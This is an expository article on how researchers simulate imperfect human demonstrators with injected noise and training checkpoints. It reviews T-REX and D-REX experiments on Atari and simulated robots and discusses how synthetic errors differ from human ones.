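# Noise injection and training checkpoints as stand-ins for imperfect human demonstrators

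## How researchers imitate an imperfect expert, and what can differ from a person

In learning from demonstrations, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a skill or estimates someone's goal from recordings of behaviour. The demonstrator is the person or system that produces the recordings, such as a person steering a robot arm with a joystick, playing a video game or driving a car. Human demonstrators are seldom perfect. They hesitate, overshoot and take indirect routes, so a method that needs flawless examples will not work well outside the laboratory.

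To test how a method handles flawed examples, researchers often create the flaws themselves. They mix random actions into a competent program's behaviour, write a formula that usually picks the better option, or stop a learning program partway through training and use it as the novice. The resulting program stands in for an imperfect human, playing the same game or moving the same simulated robot, and its score can match a person's. But it may make quite different kinds of mistakes, and a method that handles one kind can fail on another.

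### States, actions and rewards

At each step of a task, the demonstrator is in a state, such as the positions of a robot's joints and of the objects around it, and takes an action, which leads to the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a\mid s)$. Each step also brings a reward, a number that measures success, and the return is the total reward over one run, often with later rewards discounted. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that the expert may be a person at a keyboard, a scripted controller or a policy trained beforehand. In each case, the learning program receives a list of states, each with the demonstrator's action.

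Behavioural cloning treats that list as ordinary training data and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with an expert's routes through a city. A cloned policy reproduces the turns, while IRL tries to recover what the driver cared about, such as time or hills, which a planner can use on streets where the driver never went. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how applying IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

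Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so IRL has to assume something about how behaviour follows from reward, including how the demonstrator makes mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, it introduces errors into the inferred reward.

### Why experimenters use stand-ins

Speed and cost are the first reasons to replace a human expert with a program. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for a related problem, in which a teacher compares pairs of behaviour clips instead of giving demonstrations. Lee, Smith and colleagues judged real human input prohibitive because researchers can't use it to evaluate candidate algorithms quickly. A program can respond immediately and as often as the experiment needs.

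Tests on real systems are also hard for other laboratories to repeat, because scoring a new policy usually requires collecting fresh data on the system. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of datasets for learning from stored behaviour, therefore uses established simulators as a compromise. It includes some human demonstrations recorded in them.

To check whether IRL has inferred someone's goal correctly, a researcher must already know the goal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people does not solve this, because the researcher would have to assume which biases affect their answers, and a wrong assumption would go unnoticed. With a programmed demonstrator, the researcher knows the reward because the program's author specified it.

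Researchers can choose how badly a simulated teacher performs, and in what way. People have a mixture of irrationalities, some of them undiscovered, so an experimenter can't recruit someone who is short-sighted but otherwise faultless. Lee and colleagues start with a perfect simulated teacher and add one flaw at a time, such as giving a wrong answer in 10 per cent of cases, so they can attribute any loss in performance to that flaw.

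These are good reasons to use stand-ins, but they don't show that stand-ins behave like people. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained imitation algorithms on demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent and from human operators of a simulated robot hand. The best settings differed between the two sources, and they concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones. They had human data for only two tasks, door-opening and hammering, which they acknowledge is a narrow base. They also call testing on synthetic demonstrations alone a "very common practice", so many published results may not hold for human demonstrations.

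### Three recipes for an imperfect demonstrator

The simplest recipe is epsilon-greedy noise. At every step the program follows a competent policy with probability $1-\epsilon$, and with probability $\epsilon$ it draws an action uniformly at random. If $|A|$ is the number of available actions, the noisy policy is

$$\pi_\epsilon(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}1-\epsilon+\dfrac{\epsilon}{|A|} & \text{if } a \text{ is the competent policy's choice in } s,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|A|} & \text{for every other action.}\end{cases}$$

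The random draw can land on the right action, so the chance of a departure is $\epsilon(|A|-1)/|A|$, which is less than epsilon. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, use this convention for Atari games. For simulated robots, whose joints take continuous commands, they draw a whole random command vector instead. Rawat and Rust give a variant in which the random draw picks only among the suboptimal actions, so the chance of an error is epsilon itself. The two error rates differ only slightly with ten actions but by a factor of two with two actions, so it helps to check which convention each paper uses before comparing their noise levels.

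Boltzmann choice makes errors depend on their price. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The chooser picks actions with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

The inverse temperature, beta, sets how strongly the chooser favours better actions. When beta is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as beta grows, the choice approaches the optimum. In Chan and colleagues' version, the planner also accounts for its own later noise when it computes $Q$, which lowers the value of states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

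Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, each option carries a random bonus or penalty that the chooser can see and the analyst cannot, so choices look random to the analyst even though the chooser makes no mistakes. A Boltzmann demonstrator can therefore be interpreted either as making errors or as acting on reasons the analyst cannot see, and the formula is the same in both cases.

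Training checkpoints need a word on reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error on a reward. The policy depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, $\theta$, and each round of training changes them. A checkpoint is a copy saved after round $k$, before training finishes at round $K$:

$$\pi_{\text{checkpoint}}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s),\qquad k<K.$$

The experimenter picks $k$ by looking at the scores; the formula doesn't set an error rate. Brown and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every 10,240 simulation steps for the robots and every 51,200 for Atari, then chose copies that scored well above random play and well below the fully trained agent. Fu and colleagues used the same method to build their standard "medium" datasets, which hold a million steps from an agent whose training they stopped early. These datasets are still in use, for example in *Regularized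 Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026).

Epsilon-greedy noise and checkpoints also let researchers rank runs from worse to better without anyone judging them. D-REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, runs one policy at each level of a noise schedule and ranks the noisier runs lower. Checkpoints can be ranked by how long the agent had trained, and T-REX, an earlier method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, can take its demonstrations from them. Both rankings are claims about average performance, since a lucky noisy run can beat an unlucky clean one and training does not improve an agent at every step.

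### Structure, state dependence and correlation

The structure of error means which wrong actions occur and whether they form a pattern. Epsilon-greedy errors have no pattern, so a simulated driver is as likely to turn the wheel to full lock as to turn it slightly too far. A Boltzmann policy favors near misses, because it chooses a slightly worse action almost as often as the best one, but how near a miss is depends only on return. Two wrong actions of equal value are therefore equally likely, even if a person would make one much more naturally than the other.

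A checkpoint's errors have a pattern that depends on which situations the agent happened to meet in training and what the reward had taught it so far. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning may find strategies that a person would not demonstrate, and that motion planners move more smoothly and directly than human operators. Human demonstrations have their own patterns. Orsini and colleagues give the example of an operator who pauses to think, so most of the actions recorded in that state are idle and the action that matters is rare.

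State dependence means that the chance of a mistake changes with the situation. With epsilon-greedy noise on top of an optimal policy, the chance is the same in every state. If the underlying policy is itself flawed, the noise adds to its existing mistakes. Under Boltzmann choice, the chance changes only with the stakes, so poor visibility, fatigue or time pressure have no effect unless they alter $Q$. Lee and colleagues simulate the two kinds of fault separately in their benchmark. One teacher chooses by a Boltzmann-type rule with beta 1, and another gives the wrong answer at a flat rate of 0.1. For a checkpoint, the risk depends on how well the agent has learned the current state. An early checkpoint may play the opening of a game well but be nearly helpless in later levels that it has hardly ever reached, whatever the stakes there.

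Correlation is the subtlest of the three. Errors are correlated if one mistake makes another more predictable even when the current state is known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who walks to work by route A for four days, although route B is the shortest of several routes. An observer who knows the goal and assumes Boltzmann choice still predicts route B for the fifth day, with the same confidence as at the start. Laidlaw and Dragan derive this from the formula for whole trajectories, in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its return. One fixed policy would produce exactly that distribution, so the probability of the next action depends only on the current state, and the previous four days don't affect the prediction. The same holds for epsilon-greedy noise, where each random draw is independent of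 the last.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people tend to repeat an action in the same state because of consistent biases, muscle memory or limited computation. They call such departures from optimal behavior systematic suboptimality. A checkpoint's parameters are frozen, so it has the same action probabilities every time it is in a given state, and an observer who does not have the parameters can learn from one error where to expect the next. In this respect, a checkpoint resembles a person more than either kind of noise does. But it errs where it has not yet trained enough, and there is no particular reason why a person should find the same states hard.

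*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a person may still be learning during the demonstrations, whereas earlier work on modelling human error assumes a fixed human policy. A single checkpoint is also fixed, so it cannot reproduce this improvement. A person's action may also depend on earlier events in the run that the current state does not record. Fu and colleagues list this among the hazards of human data, along with the chance that no setting of the learner's network could reproduce the behaviour. They made sure that the network could reproduce the behaviour of their partially trained agents.

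### Equal scores from unequal errors

A small example with 1,000 decisions shows how much an average score can hide. Each decision is between a right and a wrong action. The right action is worth 0.1 more than the wrong one in 808 of the decisions and 3 more in the other 192. No decision affects the next, so each mistake lowers the total by exactly that difference.

An epsilon-greedy demonstrator with epsilon 0.2 errs with probability $0.2\times\tfrac12=0.1$ in every state. For a Boltzmann demonstrator with two actions and a gap of $\Delta$, the general formula reduces to

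$$P(\text{error})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}.$$

With a beta of 1, this is about 0.475 when the gap is 0.1 and about 0.047 when the gap is 3. The third demonstrator is a person who chooses wrongly all 22 times that one high-stakes state comes up, and correctly everywhere else.

| Demonstrator | Expected errors at gap 0.1 | Expected errors at gap 3 | All errors | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
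| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon 0.2 | 81 | 19 | 100 | 65.7 |
| Boltzmann, beta 1 | 384 | 9 | 393 | 65.7 |
| Person with one fixed error | 0 | 22 | 22 | 66.0 |

The demonstrators' average returns agree to within half a per cent of the loss, but their error counts range from 22 to 393. A checkpoint that had failed to learn only that state would produce exactly the same figures as the person's row. The agreement in returns also depends on how common high-stakes decisions are. If they were more common, the epsilon-greedy demonstrator would have a lower average return than the Boltzmann one, so noise levels that match two demonstrators on one task may not match them on another.

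The difference is large for behavioural cloning. Suppose the learner adopts whichever action is more frequent in each state. With the epsilon-greedy demonstrator, it finds the right action with probability 0.97 from three recordings of a state. With the Boltzmann demonstrator, it needs roughly a thousand recordings of a low-stakes state to reach 95 per cent confidence, although a wrong action there does little harm. With the person, no amount of data helps, because the more frequent action is the wrong one. Brown and colleagues expect a cloned policy to do slightly better than its demonstrator at best, and only if the mistakes fall roughly uniformly at random, a condition that an experiment with injected noise meets by construction.

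IRL can be more confidently wrong. Suppose the person takes the wrong action 22 times out of 22. If the learner assumes Boltzmann choice with beta 1, a true gap of 3 between the right and wrong actions would give that record a probability of about one in $10^{29}$. Unless evidence from other states constrains the reward here, the learner will infer that the person prefers the wrong action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the general tendency of maximum likelihood fitting to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, whether or not it is good.

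Their remedy doesn't require a model of the demonstrators' mistakes. It needs only an upper limit on the return each demonstrator loses, and it keeps every reward function that respects all the limits. The three demonstrators in the table would have practically the same limit. Kim and colleagues prove that on some datasets this set of rewards comes arbitrarily close to the correct one, while a Boltzmann-type estimator with a separate beta for each demonstrator stays wrong by a fixed amount. They prove that an estimator based on rankings can also fail this way. However, someone has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward. The experimenter can compute the limit for a stand-in but has to guess it for a person.

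### Long bad stretches from independent slips

The table applies only when decisions do not affect one another. In most tasks they do, so even independent errors can produce long spells of poor behaviour. For example, a walker on a narrow path who slips with probability 0.1 at each step will slip after ten steps on average. If climbing back takes ten more steps, the walker spends half the time off the path, even though the slips are independent.

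Brown and colleagues consider how errors from noise add up over a run of $T$ steps. If the states along the run were independent, the number of suboptimal actions would follow a binomial distribution, with an average of $T$ times the error chance. They note that this ignores compounding errors, in which one wrong action leads to states where the policy does worse. Once they allow for compounding, their bound on the loss grows with the square of $T$, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

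A recording that shows ten bad seconds in a row is therefore weak evidence that a demonstrator's errors are correlated, because the walker's recording would look the same. Testing for correlation requires checking whether a demonstrator that returns to a state where it erred before errs there again more often than its overall error rate and the stakes would predict.

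## Training checkpoints as ranked demonstrators: T-REX on Atari and simulated robots

Most inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the demonstrator looks nearly optimal, so a program that maximises this reward tends to perform only about as well as the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) to get past this limit. T-REX takes several imperfect runs, ranked from worst to best, and searches for a reward that explains the ranking. If the better runs contain more of something, such as forward motion or broken bricks, a program can pursue more of it than any demonstrator managed. D-REX later reused this reward-learning step.

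Most of the evidence for T-REX comes from training checkpoints. The paper also includes separate small tests with human players and human judges, which show directly, though roughly, what changes when people replace the program.

### How checkpoints became demonstrations

Brown and colleagues trained their demonstrators with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the true reward. In three of the tasks, a simulated robot (HalfCheetah, Hopper or Ant) had to move forward as fast as possible. The researchers trained each agent for 500 updates, saved a copy every five, recorded one run of 1,000 steps from each copy, and sorted the runs by true return. T-REX received only the worst runs, for example the worst 9, 12 or 24 for HalfCheetah.

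For each of eight Atari games, the experimenters recorded 12 full games, normally played by copies of the PPO agent saved every 50 training updates. PPO became good at Seaquest so quickly that they used every fifth update instead, and it scored nothing at Enduro for the first 3,000 updates, so they started at update 3,100. These adjustments gave them demonstrators more neatly graded by skill than human volunteers would be.

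T-REX trains a neural network $\hat r$ to assign a reward to each observed state. Let $\hat J(\tau)$ be the sum of those rewards over a run $\tau$. The model's probability that run $j$ is better than run $i$ is

$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat J(\tau_j)-\hat J(\tau_i))}},$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j),$$

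where the sum covers every pair in which $j$ ranks above $i$. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with beta 1, applied to runs instead of actions. The loss is small when the network gives the higher-ranked run the larger total. The formula remains in use: *TROFI* (2025) applies it to a ranked subset of stored runs and then uses the learned reward to label the rest.

T-REX learns from ranked runs without needing the demonstrators' actions or scores. The researchers masked the score and the number of lives on the Atari screen so that the network could not use them. Twelve ranked runs give 66 comparisons, but a ranking can expose a mistake only if worse runs contain more of it. If a bad habit appears equally often in two runs, the reward the network assigns to it adds the same amount to both totals and does not affect the comparison.

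T-REX also assumes that a run's rank usually holds for short excerpts from it. To get more training examples, it usually compares excerpts, 50 steps long for the robots and 50 to 100 observations for most Atari games, and gives each one the rank of its run. Brown and colleagues accept that some of these labels will be wrong. A weak checkpoint is probably weak in most excerpts, but a person might play well for three minutes and then lose every life in one careless stretch, and the excerpts from the good minutes would carry a low rank.

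### Better than the best checkpoint, with exceptions

Once the network had learned a reward, the researchers trained a new PPO agent to maximise it. This agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games. It averaged 221 in Breakout, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, 587 compared with 84 in Enduro, and 3,336 compared with 1,332 in Beam Rider. A form of behavioural cloning that, like T-REX, does not use the demonstrator's actions scored below the average demonstration in every game.

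The game T-REX failed at was Hero, in which the player moves through a maze, blowing up walls and rescuing people. The best demonstration scored 13,235, but the T-REX agent scored 0. *SPLASH!* (2025), a later paper on learning from ranked demonstrations, suggests that different sections of a long game are hard to compare, which would hurt a method that learns by comparing excerpts.

However, a high score doesn't prove that T-REX inferred the goal. In Q\*bert the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the agent scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800. It had found a repeatable way to make an enemy called Coily jump off the edge, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong the learned reward favoured longer games, and the agent still lost, although its score of −2 was better than the best demonstration's −6.

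Brown and colleagues measured how far the simulated robots travelled. From the worst nine HalfCheetah runs, the best of which covered 12.5 units, T-REX produced an agent that covered 46.9. On Hopper, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and T-REX covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 that PPO reached with the true reward. T-REX did much worse on Ant, even though the checkpoints were ranked perfectly. With the worst 12 runs, it reached 4.9 against a best demonstration of 1.6. With the worst 40, which included a run of 54.6, it reached only 7.3, while PPO with the true reward covered 182. Brown and colleagues attributed the weak Ant results to a learned reward that correlated less well with the true one.

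### Training time in place of the true ranking

Because sorting by true return requires knowing the return, Brown and colleagues ranked the same robot runs by when they occurred in training, assuming that later runs are better.

Ranking by time did nearly as well as the true ranking, except on Ant. On HalfCheetah, it gave distances of 51.4, 54.9 and 154.7 for the three sets of runs, compared with 46.9, 61.6 and 143.4 for the true ranking. On Hopper, the distances ranged from 10.7 to 11.4, compared with 10.1 to 15.8. On Ant's larger set, the distance fell from 7.3 with the true ranking to 1.3 with the time ranking. The test still relied partly on true scores, because the researchers had used them to decide which runs belonged to each set.

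To carry this over to people, an observer could record somebody practising and treat the later attempts as better, but would also need to know something about how the person improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a theoretical reason. One of its models is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can get good behaviour from such a learner by copying what it last did in each state. But for any method of estimating the reward itself, there is a no-regret learner on which the total error grows in proportion to time. If the learner instead makes Boltzmann choices from steadily more accurate estimates of value, the observer can recover the values by counting how often each action occurs.

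Those guarantees apply to learners that eventually perform well, but the T-REX demonstration sets contain a learner's poorest runs. T-REX has to extrapolate the improvement beyond those runs, and it usually does this well when the learner is trained with PPO.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses the learning process more directly. The observer sees the learner's policy parameters after each update, along with runs from each policy, and looks for a reward that explains the updates. A series of checkpoints can provide both the parameters and the runs, but a person practising a game provides only the runs.

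### Human novices on five games

For their human test, Brown and colleagues used recordings described in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017). Volunteers of very mixed ability had played five Atari games in a web browser, producing 2,367 playthroughs and about 45 hours of play. Brown and colleagues removed playthroughs with duplicate scores, sorted the rest by true score and chose 12 per game from novice players.

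The chosen players were weak by the standards of the dataset. Their best Q\*bert game scored 875, while the best in the whole collection scored 41,425. Removing duplicate scores also made the ranking cleaner than it would usually be with human demonstrators. As Kim and colleagues point out, ranking methods need strict preferences and don't apply when demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different things.

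| Game | Best of the 12 human runs | T-REX agent | Random play, measured by Kurin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 875 | 6,869 | 162 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 | 156 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 | 30,368 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 | 211 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best human run in three of the five games. The Video Pinball result is weak evidence, though, because Kurin and colleagues got a higher score by pressing buttons at random. Their settings may have differed from the T-REX test's, but beating these novices did not require much understanding of the game. The website saved a game whenever a player closed the browser tab, so some of the novices' scores may be low because the player got bored and quit. Brown and colleagues mention no step that removed abandoned games, so their human ranking may partly reflect the players' patience,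 which is not a factor when ranking checkpoints.

Q\*bert and Space Invaders are the only games with results for both kinds of demonstrator. In Space Invaders the agent scored almost the same with either kind, 1,033 after learning from checkpoints whose best run scored 600 and 1,092 after learning from people whose best run scored 470. In Q\*bert the best demonstrations were close, 800 for the checkpoints and 875 for the people, but the agent scored 32,346 after learning from the checkpoints and 6,869 after learning from the people.

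Neither comparison supports a strong conclusion. The two sets of demonstrations differ in more than their source, including in average score and spread of skill. Each reported result is the best of three training runs with different random seeds, so the results don't show how often the method did worse. The Q\*bert score also depends heavily on whether the agent happens to discover the trick with Coily. With the same checkpoint runs but a noisier ranking, the Q\*bert agent scored 66,082, so scores can differ by a factor of two without any change of demonstrator.

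Similar scores also don't imply similar mistakes. On Cartpole, a simulated balancing task, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports an average reward of 30.3 for human demonstrations and 26.6 for synthetic ones made with uniform noise, but it explicitly avoids concluding from this that the human and synthetic noise had the same structure.

Both T-REX tests used the true scores to rank the runs, so the test with human players did not show whether T-REX can learn from people's own rankings. It did give qualified evidence, from two games, that T-REX can learn from human play.

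T-REX failed on Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge with human demonstrations, and on Hero with checkpoints. Brown and colleagues note that all three games involve mazes and several competing objectives, which suggests that the games were the problem. But they didn't run Hero with human demonstrations or the other two with checkpoints, so the results don't show whether the game or the demonstrator caused the failures.

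For Montezuma's Revenge, checkpoints of increasing skill might not have been available, because standard agents barely improved at the game. In the scores that Kurin and colleagues collect from earlier work, two well-known agents scored 0 and 42, while the 12 human novices averaged 1,275. Experiments that use checkpoints will tend to leave out tasks like this, where people make some progress but standard agents make almost none.

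### When people judge the checkpoints

The main experiments also have the convenience of a true ranking. To test T-REX without it, Brown and colleagues showed pairs of checkpoint videos to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers read a short description of the game's goal and then chose the better video or "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers for each pair, kept the most common one, and discarded pairs that ended in a tie or in "Not Sure".

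The paper's main text reports that the resulting labels were 63 to 88 per cent accurate, but its appendix lists 58.6 per cent for Enduro, so the lower end of the range should be 58.6 per cent.

| Game | Correct crowd labels | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −2 | −13 |
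| Hero | 77.6% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 587 | 0.03 |

With these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but label accuracy poorly predicted where it succeeded. In Beam Rider, 20 of 54 labels were wrong and performance did not drop, while in Enduro, 24 of 58 were wrong and performance collapsed. In Pong, only 11 of 54 were wrong, yet T-REX scored well below the best demonstration. Luck in training explains some of this, and Enduro was also harder because T-REX needed full runs there instead of short excerpts. Which pairs people mislabel probably matters too.

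The way the researchers simulated ranking noise kept it mild. They started with the worst nine Hopper runs in their true order and repeatedly swapped neighbours at random, so the errors fell mostly among runs of similar quality, where they do the least harm. T-REX coped with up to about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, or about five of the 36 pairs. A ranking that put the worst run above the best would have at least eight wrong pairs, because each of the seven runs in between would also be out of order with at least one of those two. Such a ranking is therefore impossible at the noise level T-REX tolerated.

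Crowd workers judge each pair separately, so they can prefer the worst run to the best while getting every other pair right, and their answers need not form a consistent order. They may also share a misunderstanding, which a majority vote would preserve. On Enduro, the majority vote was 58.6 per cent accurate. If the six workers had made independent errors, and leaving "Not Sure" answers aside, each would have been right only about 53 per cent of the time. Either the workers were close to guessing or many of them were misled by the same thing, and we can't tell which from the published accuracy figures.

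Judges may make the same errors because people see intentions in an agent's behaviour. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched a reinforcement learning agent described it as remembering dangerous tiles or following a system of moves. A judge who sees a plan in a clumsy run might rate it above a run that scored higher. Clip length can also matter. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an agent trained on human judgements of short clips failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because the clips were confusing.

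Brown and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as a worst case, since the workers had not given the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random. That seems fair, because a player ranking their own games would know what they were trying to do. But randomly swapping neighbouring demonstrations in a ranking is a poor way to simulate the judgments of either workers or players.

### Crawling before walking

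The HalfCheetah runs show most clearly what a checkpoint's errors look like. The demonstrating agent first learned to crawl and later tried to move upright. Trained on the earliest set of demonstrations, T-REX produced an agent that also crawled, but faster. The middle set led to a steadier version of the best demonstrator's gait. Only the last set led to a gait that the researchers call near-optimal.

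Crawling is a systematic error, so averaging over many runs does not remove it as it would remove random twitching. The ranking does not help much either, because the better runs in the early set are also crawls. T-REX moved faster than its demonstrators but still crawled. Human beginners who share a bad habit would pose the same problem, so this part of the result plausibly carries over to people.

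A checkpoint's particular habits probably don't resemble a human beginner's. Nobody learns to run by setting the torque at each joint of a simulated cheetah, so the simulated robots have no natural human beginner for comparison. Atari games allow a better comparison. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) reports on people playing one of four games for the first time. They beat random play within a minute, and within a few minutes they had passed the scores that DDQN, another reinforcement learning agent, reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In Frostbite, reading the instruction manual raised the average score in the first game from 356 to 1,848. Many of the beginners' mistakes evidently came from not knowing the rules, and a few paragraphs of text were enough to remove them, whereas more training removes a checkpoint's mistakes much more gradually.

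People and reinforcement learning agents also make different mistakes. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared 300 people with DDQN on 90 simple video games. People took short, direct paths to particular objects. They usually touched a deadly object only a few times across all their attempts, while DDQN did so hundreds or thousands of times. Most of DDQN's contacts were with neutral objects such as walls, which it bumped into at random.

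These counts cover DDQN's whole training, including its deliberate random exploration, so they overstate what a saved copy would do. DDQN is also a different algorithm from PPO. Still, the counts suggest that a person's successive mistakes are correlated differently from a checkpoint's. A person who loses a life to some object tends to avoid it next time, but a frozen checkpoint cannot learn from its mistakes.

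A newer comparison suggests that agents differ from people more in how they learn than in the skill they end up with. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people learning unfamiliar games with DDQN and with EfficientZero, an agent that learns a model of the game and plans with it. Both agents needed orders of magnitude more experience than people to win a level for the first time. After that, people needed a median of 32 steps to win it again and EfficientZero needed 40, while DDQN needed 189. A well-trained agent of the right kind can therefore fairly imitate someone who already knows the level. Partly trained agents, which T-REX-style experiments use as novices, resemble their human counterparts least.

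Full training doesn't entirely remove the differences between agents and human players. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested Atari agents, including PPO, on simplified versions of games they had mastered. Every type of agent did significantly worse across the set, while the 128 people in the study adapted far better. In Pong, agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, so they could no longer do this when the opponent stood still. Their chance of error thus depends on something a human player would hardly notice, and this dependence isn't visible in the ordinary game, the only version T-REX's demonstrations came from.

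### Checkpoints in current experiments

Researchers still use early checkpoints as imperfect demonstrators. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, propose a method for learning from several demonstrators of unknown skill. To test it on simulated robots, they train one agent with SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and keep an early copy and the final one. They then build six "demonstrators" by mixing state-action pairs from the two copies in different proportions. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of good pairs, demonstrator $i$ has the distribution

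$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho_{\text{final}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho_{\text{early}}(s,a).$$

In one test the shares run from 0.1 to 0.9, and in a harder one from 0.05 to 0.15.

Pan and colleagues justify using the early checkpoint by arguing that experts make mistakes but still act better than at random. This is a good argument against uniform noise, but the six demonstrators still don't resemble six people, because they all make the same mistakes and differ only in how often. Mixing individual pairs also removes any record of how a demonstrator's mistake affected what it did next.

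The mixture may also make the problem easier. In the test with widely spread skill, the method distinguished good pairs from bad with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, even before it began refining its judgements through practice in the simulator. An early and a final checkpoint move so differently that their data hardly overlap. One person's good and bad decisions would probably be much harder to separate, because they often occur in nearly the same situation and sometimes involve nearly the same movement.

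## Noise levels as ranks: D-REX and the measured effect of noise on performance

T-REX needs someone to rank its demonstrations. People find ranking tedious and make mistakes, and existing recordings often come unranked. D-REX, short for Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, generates a ranking from unranked demonstrations. Brown and colleagues reasoned that if they copied the demonstrator and made the copy more and more erratic, they could rank the resulting runs without scoring them.

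D-REX is based on the assumption that a policy performs worse on average as its actions become more random. Later researchers measured how performance falls as noise increases, and some doubt that it always does. Brown and colleagues had human users in mind, such as people who can do a task but struggle to steer a robot through it. However, the demonstrations in their paper all came from PPO checkpoints.

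### From a few demonstrations to a hundred ranked runs

D-REX has five steps:

1. Train a policy by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues used one run of 1,000 steps for each simulated robot and ten runs for each Atari game.
2. Run the clone with epsilon-greedy noise at every level of a noise schedule. The robots had 20 levels, evenly spaced from 0 up to but not including 1, with five runs at each. Atari had five levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) with 20 runs at each. Both schedules give 100 runs.
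3. Label every run as better than any run with more noise. Runs at the same level count as equal.
4. Learn a reward from these labels with T-REX's ranking loss.
5. Train a new agent on the learned reward, again with PPO.

The noise is supposed to reveal what the demonstrator was trying to do. Features that decrease as noise increases, such as forward speed, are probably valuable. Features that increase, such as crashes, are probably harmful, and the reward can leave out features that stay the same. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the learned reward was lowest one frame before a shark hit the submarine.

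Brown and colleagues also show why many comparisons should help. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that correctly ranked pairs of runs arrive at random. Each pair then rules out about half of the remaining candidate rewards, so to rule out $x$ per cent of them a learner needs

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

pairs. Seven pairs are enough to rule out 99 per cent. D-REX uses far more than that, 40,000 pairs of excerpts for each Atari game, but they are not random. Nearly all of them compare the clone with a more erratic version of itself, so they provide little evidence about which of two competent ways of playing is better.

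### How added noise turns into errors

The paper's appendix works out how many mistakes a noisy clone makes. Let $b$ be the probability that the clone, without added noise, picks the best action. If it would have picked the best action, noise spoils the choice with probability $\epsilon(|A|-1)/|A|$. If it would have picked a wrong one, the error remains unless the random draw happens to land on the best action, which has probability $\epsilon/|A|$. The overall chance of an error is therefore

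$$p=b\,\frac{\epsilon(|A|-1)}{|A|}+(1-b)\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{|A|}\right).$$

When there are many actions, the terms divided by $|A|$ almost vanish, which leaves

$$p\approx b\epsilon+(1-b)=1-b(1-\epsilon).$$

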